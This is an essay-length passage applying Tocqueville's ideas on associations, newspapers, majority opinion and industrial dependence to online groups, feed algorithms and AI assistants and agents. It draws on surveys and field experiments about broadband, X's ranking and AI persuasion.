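The Nazi Party grew faster where there were more clubs of either the bridging or the bonding kind, which counts against the reply that only the wrong kind of club does harm. The distinction is Putnam's. Bridging associations, such as a German chess club that took anyone who liked chess, bring different sorts of people together, and he expected them to be benign. Bonding associations, such as a gentlemen's club that existed to keep people out, strengthen ties within a group. Bonding clubs may have had a slightly larger effect on Nazi growth, but the difference was mostly too small to be sure of. A defender of associations could still say that what matters is how members run their clubs, which the number of clubs per thousand inhabitants doesn't measure.

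Associations make people better able to act together, but whether that protects a democracy depends a good deal on the government they live under. People who can't act together at all are hardly better off, because they have no means of resisting a bad government.

### The garden club and the email list

Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, became interested in the question of online groups through his mother's garden club. The club elected her president, and she used to tell him about its debates and her tactics for getting through meetings. Eight of the thirty-eight pages in its annual handbook are bylaws. They are written in formal language that nobody in the club uses in conversation, but members can turn to them to settle disagreements. The club has governed itself this way since the 1960s.

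Meanwhile Schneider was running an email discussion group of five hundred people and wanted to do the same. The software had no tools for holding elections or settling disputes, and no template for simple rules. He could have improvised a vote, but he could also have ignored the result if he disliked it. Whoever had an administrator account held all the power, and the other members could not take it away.

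He calls this pattern implicit feudalism. Whoever starts an online group controls it, and members who object can complain or leave but can't replace the person in charge. "Feudalism" is a metaphor, and he calls it "implicit" because the companies that make the software usually talk about openness and participation. The platform sets rules for the administrators, as a king might for his lords, and competition between groups is supposed to make administrators treat members decently.

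Schneider traces the pattern to the bulletin boards of the late 1970s, which computer hobbyists ran from their own homes. Other people dialled in by telephone to leave messages. The owner could shut the board down at any time and might be legally liable for what visitors posted, so it seemed natural for him to make the rules. Later platforms kept this arrangement after the reason for it had gone. A Facebook group runs on the company's computers, but the person who founded the group still rules it.

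Schneider explains what members of online groups lack by using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (trying to change it from within). Online groups allow endless voice, but only as complaint. Schneider and his colleague Seth Frey use the term "effective voice" for the power to bring about a binding result by a known procedure, such as voting an administrator out. The garden club gives its members that power, but most online groups don't. Effective voice is also close to what Tocqueville thought people learned in associations, since members can practise giving way to a majority only if majorities decide things.

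The obvious defence of these groups is that they are easy to leave. If a moderator behaves badly, members can start another group in a few minutes, and the threat of losing them may restrain him better than an annual election would. This argument is fair for hobby groups but weaker where the group is the only place a town's residents talk to each other, because leaving then means giving up the audience and perhaps some friends. Someone who leaves whenever he is outvoted also gets very good at finding people who agree with him but never has to work with those who don't. Members of the garden club can leave too, but they can first try to elect someone else.

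Not all online groups work like fiefdoms. Wikipedia's editors elect an arbitration committee to settle disputes, and the volunteers who produce Debian, a free computer operating system, elect a leader every year under a written constitution. Schneider himself describes OneNet, an early network of bulletin boards with a constitution and a board, whose members voted the founder out of power. He also describes a failure at LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world that introduced petitions and user-made rules after one user sexually assaulted others in text. In 1996 its administrators took back a veto over the users' decisions, partly because it ran on one machine, whose owner was legally responsible. These cases show that people can govern themselves online if they want to badly enough, but that it takes a lot of extra work and the owner of the machine may still be able to overrule them.

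In a footnote to 2.2.7, Tocqueville says that a law banning certain associations does limited harm, because citizens know in advance what they may do. But if an official can decide case by case which associations are dangerous, he thinks people can't be sure what is allowed and stop forming them. He was writing about governments, and people whose group is removed from a platform can still meet in person. But if a platform can delete a group without a hearing, an organiser who has spent two years building one there has some reason to hesitate before starting another.

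Schneider's most ambitious claim is that the design of online groups has weakened everyday democratic skills and so contributed to the decline of democracy around the world. He offers little direct evidence for this and admits that much of his argument is untested. The timing also weakens his case, since the decline Putnam described began decades before most people went online. Schneider accepts that constant participation can be a burden, and few people would want to vote on the rules of every chat they belong to. The narrower claim, that most online groups give their members almost no practice in governing, seems right to me only in the sense relevant here, which is that the software rarely prompts them to decide anything together.

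### A company forum that gets people to meetings

Front Porch Forum, a network of online forums covering every town in Vermont, complicates the comparison. A family-owned company runs it, and paid staff read every post before it appears. Neighbours use it to sell furniture, ask for plumbers and argue about local issues, and they receive the posts in batches, from once a week to three times a day. By Schneider's standard it is as feudal as any Facebook group, because the company, not the members, employs the moderators and sets the terms of use.

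Yet members of Front Porch Forum report a lot of civic activity. Stroud, Murray and Graham (2024) surveyed them in February 2023 for *Front Porch Forum* and received at least partial answers from 13,473. In the past year or so, 60.6% said they had gone to a local event or public meeting because of something they saw on the forum. From the same list of actions, 19.2% said they had cooperated with others on a shared need, such as cleaning up a green space or rebuilding a playground. Among those who used each service, 81% felt they could become better-informed citizens on Front Porch Forum, compared with 26% for Facebook and 32% for Nextdoor, a commercial network for neighbours.

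These figures probably overstate the forum's effect. The respondents were a small fraction of its roughly 230,000 members and may have been the keenest. They were also describing their own behaviour, and "a local event or public meeting" could be a concert. Vermonters already go to a lot of meetings, and the Vermont Secretary of State reports that the state ranks high nationally for attending public meetings, volunteering and working with neighbours. Some of the 60.6% would surely have heard about the event without the forum.

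Even so, the forum may help in a way that Schneider's comparison misses. It works more like the local newspaper that Tocqueville thought associations needed than like an association itself. It lets people see that they share a problem, and they then decide what to do about it elsewhere. New_ Public's *The Vermont miracle* quotes the founder's view that when a flood or a difficult school budget comes, members already know more of their neighbours and have a history with them. Stroud and colleagues found that people who had lived in Vermont longer took fewer actions because of the forum, which makes sense if newcomers have the most neighbours left to meet.

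An online group that doesn't govern itself can still support self-government, provided its members have shared affairs and a place to settle them. Vermonters have both, and town meetings are one such place. In a suburb where a distant authority makes all the decisions, the same software might leave residents well informed but with no meetings where they could use what they know. Members were least likely to agree that the forum gave them access to people in power, which suggests that knowing about local affairs doesn't automatically give people influence over them.

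### What broadband did to civic life

Surveys of one forum can't show how the internet as a whole affects participation. Economists have come closer by studying places where some households got fast connections and others didn't, for reasons unrelated to how sociable they were.

Broadband in Britain long ran over copper telephone lines, and the signal weakened with distance from the local exchange. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s, when distance made no difference to a phone call. *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) combined a map of the exchanges with surveys that followed the same people from 1997 to 2017. Before broadband, distance from the exchange had made no difference to participation in civic organisations. Once broadband had spread, living 1.8 kilometres nearer reduced the likelihood of taking part in them by 4.7%, and in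 volunteering bodies and similar groups by 7.8%.

In Britain, fast internet had no detectable effect on how often people met friends or talked to their neighbours, although the data on those questions stop in 2008. Withdrawing from public life while still seeing friends and neighbours is very close to individualism as Tocqueville defined it, and the trials of AI companions would not have detected it. The British result is the best evidence so far that a digital technology can lead people to withdraw from public life without making them solitary.

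The German evidence points the other way. In the 1990s the state telephone company fitted parts of East Germany with an advanced optical network that later proved incompatible with standard broadband. About 11% of East German households were in these areas, and many of them went without fast internet for years. Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, in *Surfing Alone?* (2014), found no sign that broadband reduced volunteering, political activity or socialising. It had a positive effect on an index combining all their measures. They urge caution because these estimates have large margins of error, but their figures on voter turnout are precise enough to rule out even a small fall. Deutsche Telekom, the state company's successor, paid for part of the research.

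Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018), in *Politics 2.0*, used data on Italian municipalities from 1996 to 2013 and found that broadband substantially lowered turnout in parliamentary elections until 2008. Over the same period it encouraged local protest groups that organised online. When those groups came together in the Five-Star Movement, a new party that attracted disillusioned voters, the fall in turnout essentially reversed. Some people who had seemed to be withdrawing from politics were still willing to take part once they had a different way to do so.

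Geraci and colleagues suggest that Britain and Germany differed because people used the internet for different things. In 2005 British users were more likely to shop and play games online, while Germans were more likely to follow public affairs and deal with public institutions. Germans were also already more active in associations. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. The studies also measured different activities, and joining a club, volunteering and voting don't have to rise and fall together. The Italian case fits the explanation reasonably well, since the same internet connections had opposite effects on turnout depending on whether people used them to organise.

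All of these data end by 2017, before people had AI assistants, but if the explanation is right, it applies to assistants too. A technology that saves people time will do little for associations if people spend that time on private entertainment, but it may help a good deal if someone gives them a common purpose and a way to join in.

### When an AI agent does the organising

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. One kind of agent might organise people. For example, it could find other residents who object to the closure of a bus route, draft a petition and book a room. Another kind might bargain for its user, settling terms with the agents of other people or of a company while the user does something else.

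Supporters say that such agents would make cooperation much easier, an argument older than the technology. *Politics 2.0*, an earlier article by Sobbrio, Durante and Campante (2013) with the same title as their Italian study, quotes the legal scholar Kevin Werbach on how the internet spared like-minded people the labour of building an organisation: "A mailing-list is often enough to band together online." Economists have a more general version. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that people who harm or annoy each other could often reach a deal that suited them all if bargaining took no time or money. It usually takes too much of both, especially when hundreds of people are involved, so the deal never happens. Agents that could negotiate day and night for almost nothing would remove much of that obstacle.

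Tocqueville's own analysis gives this argument some force. He thought equal citizens struggled to act together because they were numerous, scattered and busy, and an agent could reduce those difficulties. A tenant with two jobs who can't go to meetings might for the first time have some bargaining power with her landlord.

The objection is that people who get a result without practice don't learn how to cooperate. Suppose twelve households share a potholed private road. If they meet, somebody has to chair, and the family at the far end will say that they use the road most but can afford least. The man with the heavy lorry may reluctantly agree to pay extra. The talks take three evenings, and the final split may be less fair than the one twelve agents could have worked out in a minute. But the neighbours now know who can run a meeting and who keeps a promise, so they will find it easier to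 act together when the road floods. If the agents settle it, the households get a bill and a repaired road but learn none of this about each other.

Tocqueville's warning about the state in 2.2.5 applies here with one change. He feared that people would lose the idea of combining because a government did things for them, and would then need the government to do more. Unlike a government department, an agent takes instructions from its user, so the households keep more control over the outcome than his French petitioners had. They could still lose the skill of combining. That would matter most if they had to combine against the company that supplied the agents, since they would then have to do themselves what they had always left to its software.

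How serious this is depends on what people would have done otherwise. The tenant with two jobs wasn't going to chair a committee, so she loses no practice when an agent bargains for her. The twelve households do lose practice, because they could have managed without an agent. An agent that finds the objectors to the bus closure and books the room leaves the arguing and voting to them, so it may lead to more practice, as Front Porch Forum seems to. The objection is strongest against agents that make the agreement itself, particularly in places small enough for people to reach one on their own.

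In Weimar Germany, the clubs that taught people to cooperate also put them in touch with Nazi recruiters. Neighbours whose agents do all their bargaining would have fewer such contacts, which might make them harder for an extremist party to reach through their clubs, but also harder for a democratic party or a campaign to save the bus.

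## Newspapers, common opinion and algorithms that choose what people read

Tocqueville argues that the scattered members of a large association need newspapers to find each other, and that "newspapers make associations, and associations make newspapers" (2.2.6). He also argues that equal citizens take most of their opinions from the majority (2.1.2), which can silence dissenters without using force (1.2.7). Reading the same thing therefore helps isolated people act together, but it also makes it harder for any of them to think differently. A feed, in which a platform's algorithm selects and ranks posts for each user, might weaken both effects. An AI assistant that gives millions of people similar answers might narrow the range of their opinions without helping them act together.

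### How newspapers bring people together

In a democracy, many people may want the same thing without ever learning that others do, because each of them is obscure. Tocqueville compares the newspaper to a beacon because it prints an idea that each of them had separately and draws them all towards it. They still need the paper afterwards to "converse every day without seeing each other", since most are too poor or too busy to travel.

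Only a newspaper, Tocqueville says, can "drop the same thought into a thousand minds at the same moment". He doesn't explain why it has to be the same moment, but a good reason is that each reader can then assume the others have read the same thing. Suppose a council plans to close a library, and four hundred people would go to a protest meeting, but only if they expected a crowd. If the newspaper they all read prints a notice, each of them learns about the meeting and has reason to expect the others to come. They would also learn about the meeting from four hundred identical private letters, but none of them would know that the others had received one.

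Tocqueville also connects the number of newspapers to how a country runs its local affairs. If Americans had voted only for Congress, he thinks, they would have needed few papers, because they would seldom have had to act together. But the law made them cooperate in every town and village, and each of them needed a paper to find out what the others were doing. He guesses that a people with many small local powers and no national parliament would have more newspapers than one with an elected parliament and a centralised administration.

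Tocqueville therefore expected little from abolishing newspaper taxes, which many people in France and England wanted. Britain abolished its newspaper stamp duty in 1855, and cheap daily papers appeared almost at once, so price mattered more than he thought. The rest of his claim, that a paper about a town's affairs depends on the town still deciding some of them, has held up better.

Tocqueville admits that newspapers often lead people into badly planned schemes, but he thinks there would be no common activity without them. He ends the chapter with a more serious worry, that newspapers gain influence as individuals become weaker, because a newspaper speaks to each reader "in the name of all the others". For example, people who learn of the library meeting from a newspaper also read there what everyone else is supposed to think about it.

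### When each reader sees something different

Two neighbours who open the same app may see entirely different posts. The four hundred defenders of the library could all read about its closure in their feeds without knowing that anyone nearby had done so. Feeds give some evidence of other readers, since a post usually shows how many people liked it. But a woman who sees that forty thousand strangers agree with her still needs to know whether anyone in her street does. Front Porch Forum avoids this problem because neighbours receive the same posts.

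Feeds can also form publics that no local paper could reach. *Social Media, Democracy, and the Popular Public Sphere* (Sander, 2023) argues that critics judge social media by the wrong standard. They take it from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described how middle-class people in eighteenth-century Europe formed public opinion through rational discussion. Sander concedes that online debate looks more like a rowdy bar than a salon. But he thinks the public sphere, the place between society and the state where people form public opinion, has always contained several publics struggling for dominance. Social media have strengthened a popular one. Commerce taints this public, as it taints the tabloids, but people can still use it to challenge the powerful. Some of what researchers call polarisation might therefore be good for democracy, if channelled well.

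Sander had developed part of this argument from Tocqueville in an earlier essay, *Social Media and the Political Theory of Passions* (Tocqueville21, 2022). He points out that Tocqueville feared popular passions but thought trying to suppress the strongest of them, the passion for equality, was futile. Tocqueville also didn't expect newspapers to be polite. He reports in 1.2.3 that the first one he read in America accused President Andrew Jackson of talking like a heartless despot.

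Habermas himself takes the opposing view. According to Patberg's *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?* (2025), Habermas believes that platforms fragment the public sphere and distort people's picture of it. He concludes that democracies have a constitutional duty to maintain media that include everyone and support real deliberation. The political theorist Simone Chambers replies that certain politicians, not the technology, caused the fragmentation by setting out to polarise people. Patberg thinks both sides have skipped the question of what social media are supposed to do for democracy. His answer is that they should help groups outside the centre of politics force issues on to the agenda of those inside it.

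Sander has the stronger argument about tone, because a rude newspaper can still bring people to a meeting if the whole town reads it. Fragmentation is the bigger problem for Tocqueville's theory, and Sander's defence of angry speech doesn't solve it. His argument also depends on someone channelling the anger, which usually takes an organisation with members and a programme. A feed doesn't provide one, but users sometimes build their own, as the Italian protest groups did when they came together in the Five-Star Movement.

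### What the feed experiments found

Researchers have tested how feeds affect people's political views, but not directly whether they help people to associate. The best-known trials took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. One team replaced users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two more trials. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources and the other reduced reshared posts, but neither made people less polarised.

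These results suggest that turning ranking off has little political effect, but they don't show what happens when someone turns it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks.

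Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved them to the right politically. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change. Turning the ranked feed off had no detectable effect on people who were used to it, which matches the result from Meta.

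Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by looking at whom people followed. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those users kept seeing the activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed, so turning the ranking off didn't reverse its effect. This explanation is convincing but may be incomplete. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The direction of the shift also reflects one platform at one time, and another platform's ranking might push people the other way or not at all.

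The same experiment found that ranking cut news organisations' share of posts by more than half. The researchers recorded the first hundred posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the ranked one. So although the ranked feed shows less from news organisations, in one way it makes people's reading more alike, because it favours posts that many people have already liked.

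X's ranking can show people more of the views they oppose. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked ones. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on research that found a similar pattern with personal values. The researchers suspect that people reply to posts they dislike, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) gives the sample as 715 American users and adds that the effect was stronger among Democrats. A feed like this introduces people to strangers, as Tocqueville's newspaper did, but they are strangers people want to argue with, which is a poor basis for starting an association.

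Changing how much hostility people see in their feeds slightly changes how they feel about their political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election and gave them a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model flagged political posts that expressed several hostile or undemocratic attitudes, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved those posts down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Nearly three quarters of participants said they hadn't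 noticed any effect on their experience of X.

A much longer trial found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a six-month test of five alternative rankings, run on three platforms at once with 9,386 people around the same election. On average, the new rankings lowered an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on people's knowledge of the news or their support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people could still see ordinary feeds on their phones. Even so, the results are discouraging for anyone who expects a better algorithm to reconcile the parties.

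All these trials measured individuals, but for association it also matters whether people read the same things. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to answer that with a simulation. They modelled what Twitter showed its users and what those users then retweeted, and fitted the model to the Italian debate from 2018 to 2022. When they simulated a chronological feed for everyone, the simulated users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. This happened in every month they examined. Simulated warnings about misinformation left the overlap almost unchanged.

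The simulation tracked real changes in audience separation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Pisani and colleagues also treated what politicians and newspapers posted as fixed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes what gets posted. People learn which messages spread and write more of them, which gradually alters what is available to everyone. If he is right, short experiments on readers will miss part of the effect, because their control groups also read the altered supply. Newspapers had a milder version of this problem, since, as Tocqueville noticed, a paper could survive only by printing opinions that many people already shared.

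### How equality moves trust to the majority

People have to take most of what they read on trust. Tocqueville writes in 2.1.2 that even the greatest philosopher believes "a million of things on the faith of other people". Someone who insisted on checking everything would never get beyond the preliminaries. He calls this dependence "a salutary servitude", because accepting most things without proof gives people time to examine a few of them properly. Societies need this trust too, since people who share no beliefs can't act together. Every society therefore has some intellectual authority, though societies differ in where they place it.

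In an aristocracy, people look up to a person or a class that seems wiser than they are. Equals have nobody to look up to. Because they are all alike, they doubt the judgment of any one neighbour but trust that of their neighbours as a body. If everyone has roughly the same ability to judge, it seems likely that "the greater truth should go with the greater number".

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, had already worked out when this reasoning is sound. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If 101 people judge it independently, the chance that most of them are right is about 98%. If they all copy their answer from one pamphlet, the majority is right only as often as the pamphlet is. Tocqueville's citizens may well be sensible enough to be right 60% of the time, but they don't judge independently, because by his own account they get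 their opinions from each other. They therefore trust the majority more than they should.

Tocqueville also thought that the size of the public intimidates individuals. He wrote that a man feels proud to be the equal of any one of his fellow citizens, but insignificant when he compares himself with all of them together. The public then "does not persuade to certain opinions, but it enforces them". He thought majority rule strengthened this pressure but did not create it, so some of it would exist even in an equal society under a king. He expected faith in public opinion to become a kind of religion.

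That prediction fits countries where most people broadly agree better than it fits divided ones. Tocqueville himself says in the first part of 1.2.7 that people often disregard the claims of the majority when a nation has split into irreconcilable factions. A committed Republican in today's United States is unlikely to change his mind because most Americans disagree with him, but he may well change it if most other Republicans do. If so, equality can still produce a common opinion within each side of a divided country.

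### How a majority silences people

Tocqueville writes in 1.2.7 that an American author who goes beyond what the majority will tolerate is not arrested, but his political career ends and he faces daily abuse. People who privately agree with him keep quiet and avoid him. Eventually he falls silent, as if he were sorry for having told the truth. A king could punish a man's body without changing his mind, but under a majority "the body is left free, and the soul is enslaved". Tocqueville adds that the Spanish Inquisition could not stop irreligious books from circulating, whereas the majority in America had removed even the wish to publish them.

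In Tocqueville's America, a wronged man has nowhere to turn, because the majority elects the legislature, fills the juries and makes up the militia. In Europe he could hope for protection from the people against the king, or from the king against the people. Social media can subject a dissenter to daily abuse from far more people, but someone who offends one faction online can often find allies in another. The pressure to conform therefore works best on people who can't easily leave, such as a teacher in a small town.

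Tocqueville goes too far when he says that freedom of opinion does not exist in America. William Lloyd Garrison began publishing his anti-slavery newspaper, *The Liberator*, in Boston in 1831, a few months before Tocqueville landed, and he kept it going until slavery ended. But a Boston mob dragged Garrison through the streets in 1835, which suggests that the tyranny of the majority could involve violence as well as scorn. Tocqueville's own footnotes describe both violence and the fear of it. In 1812 a mob in Baltimore killed an editor at a newspaper that opposed the war with Britain, and a jury acquitted the culprits. A Pennsylvanian told Tocqueville that free Black men had the right to vote in his state but stayed away from the polls because they feared ill-treatment.

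Under the tyranny of the majority, citizens themselves exercise power and a minority suffers from it, whereas the guardian power of soft despotism looks after everybody and has little need to punish anyone. A majority can be tyrannical only if people care enough about public questions to shun a neighbour over them, but a guardian power is safest when people don't care. A country could move from majority tyranny to soft despotism, because people who stop arguing to avoid being shunned might eventually lose interest in deciding anything.

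### Elena and her rivals

Brendan McCord, founder of the Cosmos Institute, thinks AI could combine the two dangers. In the institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, he illustrates this with an imaginary journalist, Elena, whose job is to weigh competing claims and tell readers something they might not otherwise notice. At first she uses an AI assistant to summarise long documents and sharpen her interview questions. Gradually she comes to use it for everything, and it learns her subject and style. She finishes stories faster and feels more independent than ever. But every rival who covers her subject uses the same system and gets the same consensus view, so nobody writes the story that would have challenged it.

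The example is part of a wider argument about autonomy, but it also bears on common opinion. Elena never forms a view of her own, because the assistant supplies one first. Nobody threatens her, and she has no reason to feel ashamed. Her case is therefore much closer to the trust Tocqueville describes in 2.1.2 than to the punishment he describes in 1.2.7, where an author gives up his own view under pressure.

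Journalists copied each other long before AI, rewriting the same agency reports and calling the same few experts. They also have a strong reason to differ, because an editor will soon be unhappy with stories that every other paper has too. And Elena could ask the assistant for the best case against the consensus without the social risk of asking a colleague. These are good reasons to doubt that every reporter would end up like her. But they all depend on Elena wanting something different, and in the example she no longer notices that she might. It would take experiments to find out whether many people are in her position.

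### Do assistants make people write and think alike?

Some evidence suggests that AI help makes people's writing more alike, even when it improves each piece. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could get ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others had no help. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the less creative writers gained the most. Those stories were also about a tenth more similar to each other on the researchers' measure. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but the group produced less variety as a result. Elena is in the same situation, except that these people were writing fiction and weren't competing with anyone.

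AI writing assistants can change people's opinions as well as their wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media are good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side in their posts and to say they agreed with it in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased. Few people have fixed views on this topic, so the effect would probably be weaker on abortion or immigration.

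An assistant used to persuade can also shift people's views on subjects they care about. Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters discuss the candidates with an AI model (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that this was about four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in the two previous elections. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The participants had agreed to sit through a political conversation, which few voters would do in ordinary life.

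In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults to find out what makes such conversations persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

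Tailoring arguments to each person has only a small effect, so assistants are less likely to pull people in different directions. If the same arguments work on nearly everyone, a company that wanted to influence opinion could move millions of people the same way. An assistant can also make people more alike without arguing for anything, as happened in Doshi and Hauser's study, where the writers only wanted an idea for a story.

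### Whose opinion is it?

An assistant learns from a vast amount of human writing, but its answers may not express the majority's opinion, because people who write a lot are not a representative sample of the public. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared several models' answers to about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys with those of 60 social groups. The models' answers differed from the general public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models that developers had trained further with human ratings gave answers closer to the opinions of liberal and well-educated people. These models are now old, so the direction of the bias may have changed, but the finding shows that training a system on people's writing doesn't guarantee that its answers reflect what most people think.

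The developer's choices are the other obvious possible source of the assistant's answers. A company selects the training text, tells the people who rate answers what to reward, and writes instructions that the user may never see. Yet it can't have an opinion on every question that users ask. Nobody at the company decided what the assistant would tell Elena about a planning dispute in her town, and its answer was an unintended result of the training.

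Whose opinion an AI assistant expresses therefore depends on the question. Its answer about the boiling point of water is common opinion in Tocqueville's sense, and is also true. Where the company has written a rule, such as which political questions the assistant should decline to answer, the response expresses the company's choice. Many other answers reflect the habits of the people who wrote and rated the text used to train the assistant, and no public ever debated or agreed to them. One could hold the company responsible for these answers too, since it could change them, but that would not mean the company holds the opinions they express.

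Tocqueville says that equal citizens rarely place intellectual authority "beyond or above humanity" and look for truth in themselves or in people like themselves. They would probably resist an AI assistant that claimed superior wisdom, just as they would resist a prophet. But they may defer to an assistant they see as a summary of what everyone knows, because they can do so without admitting that anyone is their superior. They would then give its answers the authority of majority opinion, even when an answer came from a company's rule or an accident of training.

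Borrowed authority could become real if most people in a town came to hold a view because the same assistant had given it to them. The view would then be the majority's opinion, and anyone who disagreed would face the pressure that Tocqueville described. But the size of that majority would be poor evidence that it was right, because its members, like Condorcet's 101 people with one pamphlet, would all have relied on the same source.

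## Factory work and dependence on employers

Tocqueville thought factory workers were coming to depend on their employers in much the same way that people give way to public opinion, without obeying anyone in particular. He makes this argument in 2.2.20, a short chapter on how industry might bring aristocracy back into a democracy. The chapter is his most direct account of what a new way of producing things does to people.

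### The pin-maker and his employer

Tocqueville starts the chapter from two findings of the economists of his day. Goods cost less when each worker repeats one small operation, and less again when the factory is large and has plenty of capital. His example of a man who has spent twenty years making heads for pins echoes Adam Smith, whose *Wealth of Nations* (1776) opens with a pin factory.

Tocqueville writes that "in proportion as the workman improves, the man is degraded." A pin-maker becomes very quick at his one task but gradually loses the ability to plan and direct work, because he never has to think about how to make a whole pin or whether there is a better way to make one. Eventually his habits leave him unfit for any other work. The law lets him take up any trade he likes, but he can't use that freedom, so he stays where he is while everyone around him moves.

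Tocqueville thinks running a large factory broadens the employer's mind, because he has to keep the whole business in view, like the administrator of a vast empire. People with little money or schooling used to run small workshops, but large factories need capital and planning, so they attract rich and educated men. Eventually the employer comes to seem born to command and the worker to obey, which Tocqueville considers a form of aristocracy.

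Equality itself contributes to this. As people's conditions become more alike, more of them want manufactured goods, and most can afford only cheap ones. The factories that produce most cheaply therefore grow, and inequality increases within industry while it decreases everywhere else.

Tocqueville gives no American example of this. He had seen industrial England, and Halikias quotes his notes on Manchester: "From this filthy sewer pure gold flows." But the chapter offers no evidence about what pin-makers were like outside work. Repetitive work may well have dulled many of them, but it didn't stop some of the Chartists from setting up and running cooperative shops.

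### Harsh but confined

The manufacturing aristocracy has no obligation to its workers. Law or custom obliged a landed noble to help his dependants through bad times, or at least he believed it did. The manufacturer wants only labour and the worker wants only wages, and the two never meet outside the factory. When trade is bad, the employer leaves his workers to public charity. Tocqueville writes that the worker is "generally dependent on the master, but not on any particular master".

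Tocqueville calls the new aristocracy of factory owners one of the harshest that ever existed, but also "one of the most confined and least dangerous". It exists only in certain industries. Its poor stay poor, but its rich keep changing as they fail or sell up, so they have no common traditions or aims and can't act as a class. They also want to use the workers rather than govern them. Even so, Tocqueville asks the friends of democracy to keep watching anxiously. He predicts that if permanent inequality ever returns to the world, it will come through this aristocracy.

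Tocqueville's chapter on wages (2.3.7) makes the manufacturers look more dangerous than this. He expects pay to rise in most trades as conditions become more equal, because small employers are too numerous to agree among themselves and workers often have something to fall back on. Large manufacturers are the exception, because they are few enough to fix wages together and rich enough to sit out a strike while their workers go hungry. They therefore share at least one aim, and they don't need traditions or political ambitions to have a great deal of power over their workers.

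### Master and servant as equals

Halikias sees the factory worker's position as a case of impersonal domination, meaning dependence on a market, an administration or public opinion rather than on a particular master. He begins with domestic servants, whom Tocqueville discusses in 2.3.5.

In an aristocracy, one family might serve another for generations, and a servant could feel his master's fame as his own. In a democracy, the servant may be a master himself one day, so he obeys only because of the contract, and outside its terms the two men are fellow citizens. Tocqueville writes that public opinion creates "a species of imaginary equality between them", although their real conditions are unequal.

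Halikias argues that this imaginary equality hides the dependence of both the servant and the factory worker. Either can leave his employer, but he then has to find another. Because both sides think of themselves as free equals who have struck a bargain, neither can openly call the relationship one of superior and inferior. The employer drops the duties that superiors used to have, and the worker resents a subordination he cannot name.

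Karl Marx also described workers who were legally free but depended on employers as a class. He traced this to economic power, arguing that people without property have to work for the capitalists who own the factories and machines, and that talk of free and equal exchange disguises this compulsion. In his essay *On the Jewish Question* (1844), citizens lead a double life, equal in politics and unequal in the economy. Halikias thinks Tocqueville's view is more worrying, because Tocqueville traces both halves of that life to the same love of equality. On Marx's account, workers could end their dependence by taking over the factories, but if Halikias is right, people who refuse to recognise any superior might still come to depend on something impersonal, such as a state that owned the factories.

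### Does belief in equality cause the dependence?

Tocqueville explains the pin-maker's dependence mostly in economic terms, citing the division of labour and the scale of capital. Equality contributes by increasing demand for cheap goods, which would happen whatever masters and workers believed about each other.

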